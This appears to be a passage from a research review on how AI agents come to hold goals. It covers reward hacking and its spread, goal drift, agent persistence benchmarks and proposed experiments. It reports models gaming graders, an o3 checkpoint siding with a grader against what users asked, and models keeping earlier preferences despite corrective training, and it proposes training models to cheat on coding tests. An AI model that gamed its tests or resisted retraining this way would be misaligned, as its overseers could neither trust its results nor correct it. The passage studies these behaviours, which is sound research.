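How far the misbehavior spreads seems to depend on how a model understands what it is doing. One partial remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions so that the exploit is closer to what the prompt asked for. The model earns the same reward for the same exploit but tends to misbehave less elsewhere. If that is right, the reward alone can't determine which aim a model learns. Khursheed and colleagues cite a related attempt that failed, in which training documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had really learned to hack.

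### An assigned task and a goal of one's own

A language-model agent can pursue a goal because someone put it in the prompt or because the agent learned it in training. Deleting the instruction removes a goal that came only from the prompt, but a learned goal would persist and appear in new conversations where nobody had mentioned it.

The CoinRun agents received no instructions, so their tendency to run right came from their weights. The o3 checkpoint's readiness to side with a grader also came from its weights, and it went against what people had asked of the model. Khursheed and colleagues also cite experiments in which models sometimes kept earlier preferences despite training meant to change them.

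Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its instructions for an assigned task over a long run. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) argues that current language models inevitably drift because they keep nothing between calls. The software resends the whole conversation with each call, and the model works out its objective again, giving most weight to the latest message. Once the conversation exceeds the model's length limit, the oldest text drops out, however important. A user might mention a food allergy in the first session and get a dangerous meal plan in the fifth, even though the allergy is on file. Natangelo doubts that larger models or longer contexts will solve this.

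He gives examples but no measurements, so his argument doesn't show how often or how quickly agents drift. It also applies only to aims stored in the conversation. The weights are the same at every call, so an aim stored there needs no memory to persist. The CoinRun agents had no memory of earlier frames, yet they ran right in level after level.

### Losing count and carrying on too long

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent keeps working until it has completed as many items as its user asked for, which is one simple form of persistence. In their benchmark, PushBench, an agent might have to find 100 files in a software project that match a description. A hidden checker accepts only valid items and counts each one once.

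In tests of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, each agent completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items and three of nine with 100. Both agents got the same results with an ordinary prompt as with one that added a checklist for tracking progress.

Success rates should fall somewhat on longer tasks, because the agent has more chances to fail. If it has a 7 in 9 chance of getting through 50 items, and 100 items are like two such tasks in a row, it should succeed about 60% of the time, or on five or six tasks out of nine. Three successes is fewer than that, but nine tasks are too few to show that the agent becomes less persistent as a task goes on.

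A larger set of experiments gives a better idea of what goes wrong. Cai and colleagues ran several models on 36 tasks of 10 to 100 items under three kinds of control software. The first simply carried out the model's actions. The second also refused to let the model stop early. The third kept a record of what the model had searched and submitted, and used it to block repeats and move the search along. The success rates in one of their two set-ups were:

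| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out actions | 3% | 31% | 31% |
| Also prevents early stopping | 8% | 33% | 47% |
| Also keeps a record of progress | 72% | 72% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 mini rarely gave up. Under the simplest software, 88% of its submissions were duplicates, and it usually kept repeating itself until it ran out of steps. It lacked a record of what it had done, and once the software kept one, its success rate rose to that of the larger models. GPT-5.4 was more inclined to stop too soon, so preventing that helped it more.

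In a second set of tasks, which involved small checks and repairs to data, the models completed none without the record and between 25% and 50% with it. Some of this improvement came from the software, which sometimes replaced a model's action with a more useful one.

These results are evidence about whether an agent can keep to an instructed task, but they are almost no evidence about whether it has a lasting goal of its own. An agent could lose count of files and still be disposed to please its grader in every conversation.

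An agent can also fail by not stopping. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate recordings of a stronger model carrying out command-line tasks. They cut the recordings off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (word fragments). Models trained on only the shortest recordings tended to stop too early. Those trained with the 12,000-token cutoff solved 29 of the benchmark's tasks at least once in eight attempts, and their successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction. With the 16,000-token cutoff, models solved 26 tasks and successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds.

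Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence, though they say only that the figures are consistent with it. The longer runs might partly reflect a different mix of solved tasks. The model also learned by imitation, with no reward, so the result can't show what a long-term reward would do. It does suggest that a model learns when to stop from its training data. Longer recordings weren't harmful in themselves. When Dang and colleagues trained first on short openings and then only on the continuations that the model already found most probable, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126.

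### Experiments that could separate the views

In most of these studies, several explanations predict the same behaviour. A better test would train an agent where all the candidate aims coincide and then separate them one at a time. In a version of CoinRun, the screen could show a score counter that rises whenever the agent gets the coin. The test levels would put the coin, the end wall and a switch that raises the counter in three different places. A further test would mirror the level, so that the agent starts on the right and the end wall is on the left.

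| What the agent learned to pursue | Choice when the three are apart | Behaviour in a mirrored level |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Coin | Goes left to the coin |
| The end of the level (a proxy) | End wall | Goes left to the end wall |
| The reward signal | Switch | Goes left to the switch |
| Nothing beyond moving right (a habit) | Whatever lies furthest right | Stays by the wall where it started |

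To choose the switch knowingly, the agent would need a memory and a chance to see what the switch does. Researchers could then vary one part of the training at a time. If agents settle on the coin as the levels become more varied, whatever else changes, that favours the view that a well-chosen reward can give an agent any goal. If agents with identical rewards develop different aims because they met the levels in a different order, that favours the shaping view. To test whether preferences also form without reward, researchers could add an object that earns nothing and change only how often it appears. Active inference agents that learn their preferences by counting should come to favour the object as it becomes more common. An agent that treats its reward as evidence should stop and ask the first time the coin is away from the wall.

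Planting opposite beliefs in language models already does part of this. A useful next step would be to train models to cheat on coding tests, then change what they believe about the grader, both in coding and in unrelated work. A model with a narrow habit would keep cheating in the same way regardless of what it believed. A model that seeks reward would switch to honest work once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and one whose goal is to make tests pass would change its behavior only on tasks with tests.

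To test whether a goal persists over time, researchers need to separate memory from motive. They could give one group of agents an aim in the prompt and train the same aim into another group, then set both to work on tasks of 50, 100 and 200 items, with and without an external record of progress. Halfway through, they would delete the instruction. If the record alone restores success, the agents had only lost track of their progress. If the trained group continues without the instruction, and returns to the aim in a new conversation about something else, it has a goal of its own. Researchers could then train the agents further on a different reward and repeat the test to see how long that goal lasts.
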